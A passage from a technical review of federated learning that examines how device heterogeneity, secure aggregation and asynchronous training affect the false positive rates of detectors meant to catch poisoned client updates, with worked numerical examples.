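Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report newer figures from Google's Gboard keyboard, where a Japanese language model trained for 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work but never completed it. This means 43% of the phones that the server asked to train never delivered an update. The 43% is not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 11.6%, which is a rate per round.

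Infrequent participation also limits detectors that rely on a client's history. With 6,500 contributions in each of 3,000 rounds, the average contributing phone took part about 2.3 times in 38 days. To protect privacy, Google let each phone contribute to an English model at most once every six days. In the first 5,000 rounds, no phone could take part more than eight times, and any one phone's contributions were at least 561 rounds apart. FLDetector would have to make its predictions across hundreds of versions of the global model.

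Jobs lighter than model training can reach far more phones. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a Meta system that collects statistics without training a model. On nearly 100 million Android phones, it gathered about 85% of the relevant data within 16 hours and over 96% within four days. Phones with slow connections reported almost as fully as those with fast ones. The job had a ten-second limit and ran at most twice a day. Its high coverage suggests that much of the bias in which phones take part in training comes from the length of the work and the conditions for starting it.

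### What a camera does to a model

Phones also differ in the data they record. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect with nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google. They fixed each phone to a tripod in a dark room and photographed the same images from 12 classes, displayed on a monitor. Each phone saved both the raw sensor data and the picture its default camera app produced, so the team could separate the effects of the sensor from those of the software.

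When a model was trained on one phone's pictures and tested on another's, its accuracy fell by 19.4% on average. A model trained on the Pixel 2 lost only 1.0% on the Pixel 5, but one trained on the Galaxy S9 lost 50.7% on the Galaxy S22. With raw data the losses were larger, averaging between 32% and 56% depending on the phone tested. The camera software therefore reduces the differences between sensors.

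Image-processing software also creates differences. Kim and colleagues trained a model on pictures from one fixed processing chain, then tested it on pictures processed with one step left out. Omitting white balance, which corrects colours for the lighting, cut accuracy by 56.0%, and omitting the brightness and contrast adjustment cut it by 49.2%.

A different camera can shift a client's data even when the scenes and labels stay the same. Suppose one phone records a grey wall as equal amounts of red, green and blue, (100, 100, 100). Another phone's software multiplies red by 1.2 and blue by 0.8, so it records the same wall as (120, 100, 80). The software does this to every picture, so all the phone's inputs shift in the same direction, which is feature skew relative to the first phone's data. A model trained on the first phone makes larger errors on these pictures, and training on them probably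 pushes its parameters in a consistent direction that clients with the first phone do not share.

That last step is an inference, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare updates or run a detector. But it gives a reason to distrust tests that simulate feature skew with random noise, which barely affected the detectors in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Unlike a colour shift, which is the same in every picture, noise differs from picture to picture and partly averages out during training.

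The effect is smaller when many kinds of phone train together. Kim and colleagues assigned phones to clients by market share, so the Galaxy S6 and S9 made up 65% of clients. The resulting model was 3.2% to 16.9% less accurate on the other seven phones. The S22 did worst although it was the third most common, so rarity alone does not explain which phones do worse.

More than 500 smartphone models are released each year. When Kim and colleagues left one phone out of training, accuracy fell on the S9, as expected, but rose on three older phones. A detector's response to a new phone would therefore be hard to predict from the phone's age or its absence from earlier rounds.

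Other sensors vary too. In a test on heart recordings from four types of sensor, a model's heart-rate estimates for the same person differed by 31.8% on average.

Clients can reduce the problem by randomly varying colours and contrast while they train. Kim and colleagues' method does this for clients whose data the global model already fits well, and it also averages the model's parameters over the course of local training. It cut the variance in accuracy between the nine phones by 79.5%, but the cut was only 6.3% on a dataset of real users' pictures from more than a thousand types of device.

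### What platforms offer

Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three list a robust aggregation rule: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Cambridge's Flower. All three offer Krum, and two also offer Bulyan. The other 11 list no protection against poisoning. Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake of defences to complexity, computing costs and the need for extra infrastructure.

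The list covers features of software packages, some of which only run simulations, so it does not show which features operators turn on. For example, Google's entry is its simulator, TensorFlow Federated, which is listed without secure aggregation, although Google's production system uses it.

Seven of the 14 platforms offer secure aggregation, and ten have some cryptographic means of hiding updates. Chen and colleagues criticise attack papers that assume the server cannot see individual updates, because more than half of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation. However, three of the five industrial platforms without it offer homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read, and this weakens the objection.

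### Why secure aggregation blocks inspection

Operators hide updates because the updates can reveal private data, as *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains. In secure aggregation, clients mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum.

Suppose clients A, B and C have one-number updates of 4, 5 and 90. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 17 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the secret to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

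- A sends 4 + 17 + 8 = 29.
- B sends 5 − 17 + 30 = 18.
- C sends 90 − 8 − 30 = 52.

The server adds the three messages and gets 99, the correct total, but it cannot determine that C's update was 90. Real masks are random over such a wide range that a single message reveals nothing about the client's update. A detector that measures distances between clients' messages would be comparing the masks.

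In Google's 2019 system, the protocol's overhead grew with the square of the number of clients, which limited each sum to a few hundred clients. The server therefore divided each round's clients into groups, ran the protocol in each group, and added up the group totals, which it could see. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes a more efficient version that handles thousands of clients per round and that Google has used for Gboard.

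A server could look for unusual groups, much as it would with bucketing, but a single attacker would be harder to detect this way. In random groups of 100, averaging shrinks the ordinary differences between clients about tenfold and one attacker's deviation a hundredfold, so the attacker stands out about a tenth as much. If the server dropped the attacker's group, it would also drop 99 honest clients.

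Meta's statistics system reads individual reports only inside protected hardware that the operator cannot look into, and it discards each report after adding it to the total. Phones send their reports through an anonymous channel, so the server cannot recognise individual clients or build up a record of trust for them.

In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data, and protected hardware on the server does the training, running only programs that Google has published in advance. Daly, Xiao and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and interruptions rarely stopped a phone from uploading. Phones do not compute updates, so slow ones no longer send shorter updates. A malicious phone could still upload false data, but it could not send an arbitrary update.

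In principle, a published program could include a detector that examines each client's contribution inside the hardware, though Daly, Xiao and colleagues do not describe one. Attackers could read the detector's rule because the program is published, and clients' data and cameras would still differ.

### False positive rates from live systems

None of these reports from Google and Meta gives a false positive rate for a live detector. When secure aggregation hides individual updates, the operator has no per-client flags from which to calculate this rate. Without secure aggregation, the operator would still need to know which clients were honest, for example by enrolling its own test phones.

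Operators do test finished models. Google compared a new English keyboard model with the old one, running each on 3.5 million phones and measuring typing speed and how often users changed the suggestions. These averages can reveal a bad model, but they could easily miss a small group of honest phones that a detector kept excluding.

There is therefore no figure from live deployments to check the laboratory rates against. FLAME flagged between 22% and 37.5% of honest clients in Li, Gu and colleagues' tests, but those tests simulated populations with a single kind of skew. Real phones could produce more false positives, because their cameras, sensors and software versions add differences that the tests omit. They could also produce fewer, because some platforms limit the length of each phone's update, as Google does when it trains its keyboard models with differential privacy. A detection rule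 based on length would then have less variation to act on.

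## Experiments with slow, late and missing clients

In Yang and colleagues' simulation, about one in nine selected phones failed to deliver an update. Device limits also change the updates that do arrive, and would even if every client held identical data.

### Fewer local steps

An update is the sum of the client's gradient steps, so if the gradients stay roughly equal, its length is proportional to the number of steps, S. In that case, a slow phone that finishes one pass over its data instead of five sends an update about a fifth as long.

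The true figure is usually somewhat higher. Gradients shrink as the model fits the client's data, so early passes contribute more than late ones. Each gradient also contains random noise from its batch. This noise partly cancels across steps, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps, and a fifth of the steps leaves 45% of the noise but only about 20% of the signal. The direction of a short update is therefore less reliable too.

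A server could compensate by dividing each update by the number of steps the client took, but it would have to trust the client's own count. A malicious client that made five passes and reported one would have five times the influence.

### Late updates

Suppose an update arrives at version t of the global model with staleness τ. Theorists usually assume that a client's gradient changes at most L times as fast as the model does:

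‖∇Fₖ(Gₜ) − ∇Fₖ(Gₜ₋τ)‖ ≤ L ‖Gₜ − Gₜ₋τ‖

The gap between a late gradient and a fresh one is thus limited by how far the global model has moved in the meantime. If the model moves at most m per version, the gap is at most Lτm. Once this limit exceeds the length of the fresh gradient, the late gradient may point the opposite way. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption to prove that its method converges, and the squared error from lateness in that result grows with the square of the maximum delay. Such proofs need a maximum delay, but *Federated Learning* (2019) points out that delays in federated systems can last hours or days, or have no limit.

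### Missed rounds

A client that skips rounds leaves gaps in the history that some detectors need. FLDetector's prediction, for example, becomes less accurate the further the global model has moved since the client last took part.

Absent clients also change the make-up of a round. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the expected malicious share of the participants as

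f·p_B / (f·p_B + (N − f)·p_H)

Here f of the N clients are malicious, and p_B and p_H are the probabilities that a malicious client and an honest client take part. If 10% of clients are malicious and always online, while honest phones are available 20% of the time, 36% of participants are malicious. Maric and Abbas suggest capping the weight of clients whose participation rate is far from the normal honest rate. That rule would also cap the weight of an honest phone that stays on a charger all day.

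### An example with identical data

Suppose a model has two parameters and every client holds the same data, for which the best model is (10, 10). Five passes of local training close half of the remaining gap in the first parameter and a tenth of the gap in the second. The global model starts at (0, 0) and moves by the ordinary clients' update in each round. After four rounds it has reached (9.38, 3.44), which is much closer to the best model in the first parameter than in the second.

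The table shows four updates that reach the server in the fifth round. The malicious client swaps the two numbers in an ordinary update, which slows learning of the second parameter.

| Client | Update | Length | Angle from ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: five passes on the current model | (0.31, 0.66) | 0.73 | 0° |
| Slow: one pass on the current model | (0.08, 0.14) | 0.16 | 5° |
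| Late: five passes on the model from four versions ago | (5.00, 1.00) | 5.10 | 53° |
| Malicious | (0.66, 0.31) | 0.73 | 39° |

A length filter drops updates less than half or more than twice as long as the ordinary update. It flags the slow phone, whose update has 22% of the ordinary length, and the late phone. A direction filter, which drops updates more than 45° from the ordinary update, also flags the late phone. Both filters accept the malicious client.

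The global model has moved a distance of 9.99 since the late phone started, and the update changes at most half as fast as the model, so the late update can differ from a fresh one by at most 4.99. The actual difference is 4.70, which is within this bound. If the server rescaled all updates to the same length, the slow phone would pass both filters, but the late phone would still fail the direction filter.

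### Why comparing a round's updates stops working

In the example, the server had ordinary updates from the current model for comparison, which most detectors need. In synchronous training, all clients in a round start from the same global model, and the server waits for their updates before combining them.

Asynchronous training removes both conditions. The server changes the global model as soon as any client reports and sends the new version back to that client. Fang, Liu and colleagues, who presented AFLGuard, a detector for asynchronous training, point out that a single update arrives with nothing to compare it with. The server could save earlier updates, but they started from other versions of the model, so the differences between updates would reflect lateness as well as data and poisoning. Krum, FLAME and the other rules that look for a cluster within a round therefore do not carry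 over directly.

In some systems, which Gao and colleagues call semi-asynchronous, the server waits until a fixed number of updates has arrived, whatever model version each started from. This gives a detector a batch of updates to compare, but the batch still mixes versions.

*AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) examined such batches with 500 clients training on MNIST, where the server combined updates whenever 150 had arrived. In a two-dimensional plot, updates with the same staleness gathered around a common centre, and uneven data spread them further from it. Kang and Li say that even with IID data, the gaps between versions were larger than the gaps between poisoned and genuine updates, though they give no distances. Part of the effect arises because they compare whole local models, which include the version each client started from, rather than just the change each client made.

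### Comparing clients that started from the same version

AsyncFilter sorts clients by staleness before it compares them:

1. The server keeps a running average for each level of staleness.
2. It scores each client by its distance from the average of its own group.
3. It splits the scores into three clusters, drops the clients in the highest, accepts those in the lowest and holds back the middle cluster for a later round.

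The middle cluster is meant for honest clients with unusual data. With two clusters instead of three, AsyncFilter rejected too many of these clients and accuracy fell. But one of the three clusters always has the highest scores, so the rule drops at least one client in nearly every round, even if all clients are honest.

Kang and Li tested AsyncFilter with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, using Dir(0.1) data. The server combined updates once 40 had arrived and accepted only those with staleness below 20. On CIFAR-10, under an attack that adds small shifts to the average honest update, accuracy was 52.0% with no defence, 48.5% with FLDetector and 60.2% with AsyncFilter. With no attack, FLDetector lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points on the four datasets, which Kang and Li think is because it ignores staleness.

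They then varied speed and data skew, one at a time. A Zipf distribution sets processing times, and they raised its parameter from 1.2 to 2.5 to make the phones' speeds more uneven. This may have made the speeds more even instead. If processing times come straight from an untruncated Zipf distribution, 18% of clients get the shortest time at 1.2 and 75% do at 2.5. The accuracy figures fit this reading. On Fashion-MNIST, under an attack that pushes the model backwards, accuracy with no defence rose from 72.2% to 83.7% when the parameter was raised, so the test meant to be harder was easier.

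On the same dataset at Dir(0.01), an extreme skew, AsyncFilter helped against two attacks, but against two others accuracy was 3.0 and 4.7 points lower than with no defence. Excluding honest clients may have reduced accuracy more than the attacks did, but Kang and Li report only accuracy, so the number of honest clients AsyncFilter dropped is unknown.

Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, adapted FLAME for late clients in a system called Catalyst. To guard against f malicious clients, the server waits for 2f + 1 updates on the latest model, clusters them by angle and uses the largest cluster to make the next version. When a late update arrives, the server clusters it with the earlier updates from the same version. If the late update passes this check, the server adds it to the next model, giving older updates less weight. The server discards updates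 more than a few versions old.

Catalyst tolerated attacks well in tests with 40 clients, ten of them faulty. After 7,000 seconds of training on CIFAR-10, it reached 64.6% accuracy without an attack and 68.7% when the faulty clients reversed and enlarged their updates. BASGD, which averages updates in groups and takes a median, reached 42.8% without the attack and 39.3% with it. In another test, a version of FLAME that used only the first 2f + 1 updates did worse than Catalyst when f was small, because it ignored the slow clients' data.

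The lateness in these tests was mild. Computing times had a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so a slow client might take 140 seconds and would normally be one version late. The first updates to arrive may also include a higher share of attackers than the population does. Cox and colleagues allow malicious clients to communicate arbitrarily fast, and ten fast attackers would make up 10 of the first 21 updates, or 48%, although they are 25% of clients. Cox and colleagues report accuracy and backdoor success but no false positive rate.

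### Comparing clients with their own past

Other detectors compare an update with the same client's previous one. *SecureAFL* measures how fast a client's gradient changes relative to the model:

λ = ‖new gradient − previous gradient‖ / ‖model used now − model used then‖

Dividing by the distance between the two models accounts for lateness, because a client's gradient should change more when the client has skipped many versions. The server rejects an update if its λ is above the 80th percentile of all values so far. It then estimates an update for every other client from that client's past updates, and takes the median of the real and estimated updates.

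A percentile threshold fixes the share of updates rejected in advance. If λ has a stable distribution during training, about a fifth of updates exceed the 80th percentile even when no client is malicious. If 5% of updates are malicious and all of them exceed the threshold, 15 of every 95 honest updates do too, a false positive rate of 16%. Gao and colleagues usually made 20% of clients malicious, the share at which this threshold could in principle reject every attacker and no honest client.

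An older method, Kardam, is stricter. According to *AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), it accepts a client only if a similar ratio for that client is below the median for all clients, so about half of honest clients should fail. Yet in the paper's tests without an attack, Kardam raised the error only from 26% to 29% on CIFAR-10, though it raised it from 15% to 29% on Fashion-MNIST.

Heavy filtering also did little damage in one of Gao and colleagues' tests. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, lowering the percentile from 80 to 40 should have made the filter reject about 60% of updates, but the error rose only from 12% to 13%. The estimated updates probably made up for the missing ones. Without the estimates, and with the filter at the 80th percentile, the error was 17%, compared with 12% for training with no defence. The estimates are rough, with an average error of 81% of the true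 update's length early in training and 59% near the end.

*SecureAFL* kept error rates low in tests with 50 clients as the maximum delay rose from five to 50 versions. It also kept them low in separate tests as the FCJ bias rose to 0.9. Several older defences got much worse in both sets of tests. Gao and colleagues report the model's error and the attacks' success, but not how many honest clients the filter rejected.

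*FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also allows for devices that can train only part of the model. The server gives weaker devices a smaller model and fills in the missing parts of their updates with values from their earlier updates. It then measures the distance between each completed update and the global update from the model version the client trained on. If the distances form more than one cluster or contain outliers, the server splits the clients into two groups by distance and removes the group with larger distances. If the distances form a single cluster, it removes nobody, so in principle it can keep every client when all of them are honest.

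Wang and colleagues report detection errors from a test with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, in which the server combined updates after every ten arrivals. The paper's table and text differ on which column holds false positives. The reported detection accuracies fit the text better, so the table below follows the text.

| Detector | MNIST, backdoor: honest flagged / malicious missed | CIFAR-10, backdoor | CIFAR-10, false labels |
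|---|---|---|---|
| FedHAN | 5% / 15% | 8% / 12% | 14% / 31% |
| FLDetector | 11% / 15% | 17% / 78% | 15% / 71% |
| FoolsGold | 44% / 31% | 32% / 83% | 33% / 81% |

These rates are averages over all honest clients. Wang and colleagues do not give a separate rate for late clients or for those with small models, so the 8% on CIFAR-10 could be spread evenly or fall mostly on the weakest devices. The devices were also fairly similar. Their capacities followed a normal distribution around one half with a standard deviation of 0.05, so nearly all of them trained either 50% or 75% of the parameters.

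### Using trusted data on the server

A server with its own clean data can compute a reference update without waiting for clients. *Zeno++* (2019) was designed for unlimited delays and any number of malicious clients. It accepts a client's update if the angle between that update and the reference update is less than 90°, then rescales it to the length of the reference update.

Fang and colleagues point out that honest updates can fail this test, because the client and server may both be using old models and may hold different data. In their CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, Zeno++ had an error of 41%, against 26% for training with no defence. Some of the extra error may come from the rescaling.

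AFLGuard accepts an update if its distance from the server's update is at most λ times the length of the server's update. This λ is a fixed setting, unrelated to the ratio in *SecureAFL*. Fang and colleagues chose a λ of 1.5 or 1.8 using 200 further examples that matched the clients' combined data.

With λ above 1, the rule accepts every very short update, since the distance between a zero update and the server's update is just the length of the server's update. A slow phone that sends a fifth of its normal update will therefore usually pass. At λ = 1.5, an update as long as the server's passes if its direction is within 97° of the server's, and one that points in the opposite direction passes if it is no more than half as long. If the server's reference in the worked example equals the ordinary update, AFLGuard accepts the slow phone and rejects the late one, whose distance from the reference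 is 4.70, above the limit of 1.09. It also accepts the malicious client, whose distance is 0.49.

In Fang and colleagues' tests, 20% of clients were malicious, delays were up to ten versions, and half of the server's 100 examples came from a single class. Without an attack, the error on CIFAR-10 was 26% both with AFLGuard and with no defence. Under five attacks, it was between 29% and 36% with AFLGuard and between 40% and 90% with no defence.

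AFLGuard did worse in later tests by Gao and colleagues. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, its error was 22%, against 12% with no defence, and it got much worse as the clients' data became more uneven. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the server's examples resembling the clients' data less and less. Neither paper gives AFLGuard's false positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the extra error came from rejecting honest clients.

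Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that uneven data and devices undermine both similarity checks and checks against a client's history. Their method, Belisa, trains a reference model on public data and compares how clients' models represent inputs. Under attack, its average test error was 0.42 times that of earlier methods.

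### How the tests simulated lateness

The table compares how the five main studies made clients late and what they reported about honest ones.

| Method | Clients (malicious) | Source of lateness | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncFilter | 100 (20) | Processing times from a Zipf distribution | Not reported |
| Catalyst | 40 (10) | Computing times of 100 ± 20 seconds | Not reported |
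| *FedHAN* | 50 (10) | Server combines updates after every ten arrivals | 0% to 14%, stragglers not separated |
| *SecureAFL* | 50 in most tests (20%) | Random delay of up to ten versions, or up to 50 | Not reported |
| AFLGuard | 30 to 100 (20%) | Random delay of up to ten versions | Not reported |

In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the server picks a random client in each round and gives it a random recent version of the model. Fang and colleagues also draw delays at random. A client that is ten versions late in one round may therefore be on time in the next. A real slow phone tends to be late every time, so a detector's errors on late updates would repeatedly affect the same person.

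*Sageflow*, by Park, Han and colleagues, also relies on server data. Its experiments include a scenario with stragglers and no attackers, so poisoning cannot explain any lost accuracy there.

### Slow devices with unusual data

Kang and Li varied lateness and data skew only one at a time, as did Gao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues combined two levels of device capacity with two levels of skew, but they report only the model's accuracy for these combinations. When skew increased from Dir(0.8) to Dir(0.3) on MNIST, FedHAN's accuracy fell by 1.8 points with larger models and 2.6 with smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell by about two points with either. *FedStale* (2024) also varied heterogeneity in data and participation together. Its analysis shows that reusing old updates can help or harm depending on the levels of both, but it does not study attacks.

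None of these experiments made slow clients more likely to have unusual data. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (2022) gives a reason to expect such a link, since a device's memory and speed may reflect its owner's income and demographic group.

Suppose that 20 of 100 honest clients are slow and 20 hold a rare class. If the two traits are independent, four clients have both, whereas all 20 slow clients hold the rare class if the traits coincide. The overall amounts of slowness and skew are the same in both populations.

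A detector might compare clients only with others of the same staleness and flag any that stand out. In the independent population, it would flag 20 honest clients, because the four slow clients with rare data stand out among the 16 ordinary slow ones, and the 16 fast clients with rare data stand out among the 64 ordinary fast ones. In the linked population, it would flag none, because all the slow clients have rare data and all the fast ones are ordinary.

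A detector that compares late updates with the fast majority from the same version, as Catalyst does, could flag the 20 rare-class clients in both populations. The false positive rate among slow clients would then be 20% in the independent population and 100% in the linked one. A researcher who looked only at the linked population could blame lateness, although the clients' rare-class data caused every error.

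## Tests with no attacker, and error rates for honest clients

Of the five main studies of late clients, only Wang and colleagues' reported how many honest clients its detector flagged. Researchers can measure this simply by running the detector on a population with no malicious clients. Every flag is then an error, so the share of clients flagged is the false positive rate. The distance rule in the worked example fails this test. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator also did badly on it in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, each flagging at least a quarter of the honest clients.

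Many papers run a weaker version of the no-attack test that checks only the model's accuracy. Gangwal and colleagues, who built the KeTS detector, use "fidelity" for the goal that a defended model should, with no attack, be about as accurate as one trained by plain averaging. A defence that fails this test is clearly harming honest clients, but one that passes may still be excluding many of them.

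### Accuracy with no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues ran an early version of the accuracy test on MNIST. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them into equal parts, one per client. With 24 clients, the number given in the paper's appendix, about 12 clients hold only the most common digit, six hold only the second most common, and three hold only the third. The last three clients hold the other seven digits.

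| Rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.75% |

Plain averaging lost almost nothing on the uneven split, so the losses came from the rules and not from the data alone. Centred clipping also kept its accuracy. It pulls distant updates closer to a reference point, so every client still has some influence.

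Test accuracy understates the losses because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. A model that recognises only the two most common digits scores about 75%, and one that recognises three scores about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the failing rules learned only the two or three most common digits. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, such a model would score 20% to 30%. Larger batches would not help, because the updates differ due to the clients' data as well as random noise.

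Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, use the term selection bias for a rule's tendency to favor some honest clients over others. If honest updates form two clusters, one for each class, a rule that always picks the larger cluster trains a model that predicts that class for everything. They propose that a rule should return the true average of the honest updates whenever no client is malicious and each client has enough data to remove the sampling noise.

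Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, compared Krum with undefended training when there was no attacker. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and the data was mildly uneven across clients (Dir(1)). On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, Krum reached 72.7% and undefended training 81.5%. On MNIST the gap was only 0.9 points.

### Preparing for attackers who are not there

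In the same comparison, a filter that rejects the longest updates had exactly the same accuracy as undefended training on MNIST, EMNIST and AGNews, as it would if it rejected no clients. Sun and colleagues state that their component tests set the number of clients to reject to zero in runs without attackers, and the matching accuracies suggest that the main comparison did too. In deployment, the number of attackers is unknown, so a no-attacker test is informative only if the detector keeps the settings it would have in deployment.

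Sun and colleagues also tried this on MNIST with their own detector, FUSE. They configured it for four malicious clients and then reduced the true number from four to zero. FUSE always rejects the number of clients it is configured for, so with no attackers it rejected four of the ten honest clients in each round, a false positive rate of 40%. The share of the honest clients' total weight that reached the model fell, in the worst case, from 84% to 61%. Accuracy hardly changed, so FUSE would have passed a fidelity test.

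Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, calls the accuracy that robust rules lose on uneven data the "robustness tax" and tries to remove it. FedTether measures each update's squared distance from the median update and converts it to a score:

z = (distance² − median distance²) / s

Here s measures how much the squared distances typically vary. Updates with a score of up to 3 keep their full weight, and the weight falls exponentially above that. If no update scores above 3, the rule is identical to plain averaging. With ten clients and Dir(0.3) data, FedTether tracked plain averaging almost exactly as Al-Masri raised the number of malicious clients from zero to four.

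Honest clients can still score above 3, however. In the worked example without the attacker, the median update is (1.0, 0.0) and the client with the rare class has a squared distance of 4.0 from it. The median squared distance is 0.015 and s is 0.0075, so this client scores about 531 and its weight is practically zero. FedTether avoids down-weighting honest clients only where they are spread fairly smoothly. A single unusual client among nearly identical ones still loses practically all its weight.

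Testing without attackers can also underestimate the false positive rate, because attackers can make honest clients look suspicious. Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector in which malicious clients send roughly the update that the detector predicts for them, plus a change about as large as its usual prediction error. On MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious and one gradient per round, FLDetector missed every attacker and flagged 45% of honest clients. It had flagged no honest clients under a simpler attack on the same dataset.

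### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a low false positive rate produces mostly wrong flags if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 clients include ten malicious ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 9.5 malicious clients on average and 99 of the 990 honest ones. Only 9.5 of the 108.5 flagged clients, or about 9%, are malicious. In general, if π is the malicious share of clients, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the malicious share of flagged clients is

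πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table keeps the same two error rates and changes only the number of attackers.

| Malicious clients per 1,000 | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 99.9 | 1% |

The first row uses the same malicious share as Ye and colleagues. Khan and colleagues used 20%, the usual figure in earlier work, but they consider it unrealistic in large systems. On the StackOverflow dataset, which has about 300,000 clients, an attacker would have to control 60,000 devices to reach that share. For half the flags to be correct when 1% of clients are malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1%.

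Rare attackers may also do less harm. On StackOverflow, an untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 5% of clients were malicious. That result may not hold on other datasets, since Khan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found some damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 when only 0.01% of clients were malicious.

A server could wait for a second flag before it acts. If errors were independent between rounds, this would cut the false positive rate to 1% and the true positive rate to about 90%, and nearly half of the clients flagged twice would be malicious. But errors caused by heterogeneity are not independent, and if the same 99 honest clients look unusual in every round, waiting for a second flag would clear none of them.

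### Who the wrongly flagged clients are

An average false positive rate can hide a group that the detector nearly always rejects. Suppose a detector flags 2% of typical honest clients and 40% of an unusual tenth of them. The average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which looks much better than the 10% above. But among 990 honest clients, the detector flags about 18 of the 891 typical ones and 40 of the 99 unusual ones, so the unusual tenth receives about 69% of the false positives.

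Sun and colleagues measured this for the clients that the model serves worst. They used q-fair learning, which gives more influence to clients with a higher loss. Each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q, and the experiments used q = 1. If two clients would otherwise send the same update but have losses of 0.5 and 2.0, the second sends one four times as long. A malicious client that makes an ordinary update four times longer sends the same message, so a filter based on length cannot tell the two clients apart.

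The server sampled ten honest clients per round, and the attacker added four malicious ones. The table gives the share of the highest-loss fifth of honest updates that each method rejected, and then the share of malicious updates it rejected. The figures are averages over seven attacks.

| Dataset | Length filter (H-nobs) | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% / 63.3% | 0.3% / 27.1% | 0.2% / 98.7% |
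| MNIST | 35.7% / 61.1% | 5.6% / 36.8% | 1.7% / 96.1% |
| EMNIST | 24.0% / 66.1% | 0.0% / 14.3% | 0.0% / 99.8% |
| AGNews | 22.2% / 68.6% | 0.0% / 29.7% | 9.7% / 85.7% |

If the length filter rejects exactly four updates per round, its overall false positive rate on MNIST is about 16%. The rate is then about 11% for the four-fifths of honest clients outside the high-loss group, less than a third of the rate for that group. Under the worst attack on MNIST, the filter rejected 91.7% of the high-loss honest updates. BOBA rejects few of these clients' updates mainly because it rejects few updates of any kind.

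FUSE did much better on both counts, but the server knew the exact number of attackers. Despite its good average on AGNews, FUSE rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones under one stealthy attack.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that, with no attack, its detector left the model about as fair as plain averaging did, as measured by equalised odds and demographic parity. Both measures describe the model's predictions, so they do not show how many honest clients the detector dropped.

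### What wrongful exclusion costs

The main technical cost is accuracy on whatever the excluded clients know and others do not, and overall accuracy can hide it.

Khan and colleagues show that overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in some classes. They removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images in nine of the ten classes and trained with a trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 71% reached on balanced data, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 52%. Under attack, the imbalanced model had a higher overall accuracy than the balanced one, 48% against 43%, although its per-class average had fallen to 27%. The trimmed mean removes extreme values of each parameter, not whole clients, so these losses come from imbalance and the attack together, but they still show why a test for wrongful exclusion needs per-class accuracy.

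Wrong flags can also weaken the repair of a poisoned model. FedRecover, which repairs a model after training, relies on a detector to identify the malicious clients. The server then repeats the training without them, mostly using estimates based on the other clients' stored updates and only occasionally asking those clients for real ones. Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover with imperfect detection results on 300 FEMNIST writers, 60 of them malicious. They set the false positive rate and the share of attackers missed to the same value, which they varied between 0.1 and 0.5.

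The model reached 82% accuracy without an attack and 66% after one. FedRecover raised the poisoned model's accuracy to 74%, but only to 67% when both error rates were 0.3. When both rates were 0.5, every writer's accuracy was below that of the poisoned global model.

Khan and colleagues blame the attackers who were not removed. The two error rates always moved together, so the experiment does not isolate the harm from removing honest clients. Simple arithmetic shows one way that removing them matters.

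| Both error rates | Malicious clients left | Honest clients left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 216 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 18 | 168 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 120 | 20.0% |

At 0.3, the detector misses 18 attackers and removes 72 honest clients, which leaves a malicious share of 9.7%. The share would be 7.0% if the detector had missed the same attackers but kept every honest client. At 0.5, the detector is no better than chance, so it removes half of the honest data and leaves the malicious share unchanged.

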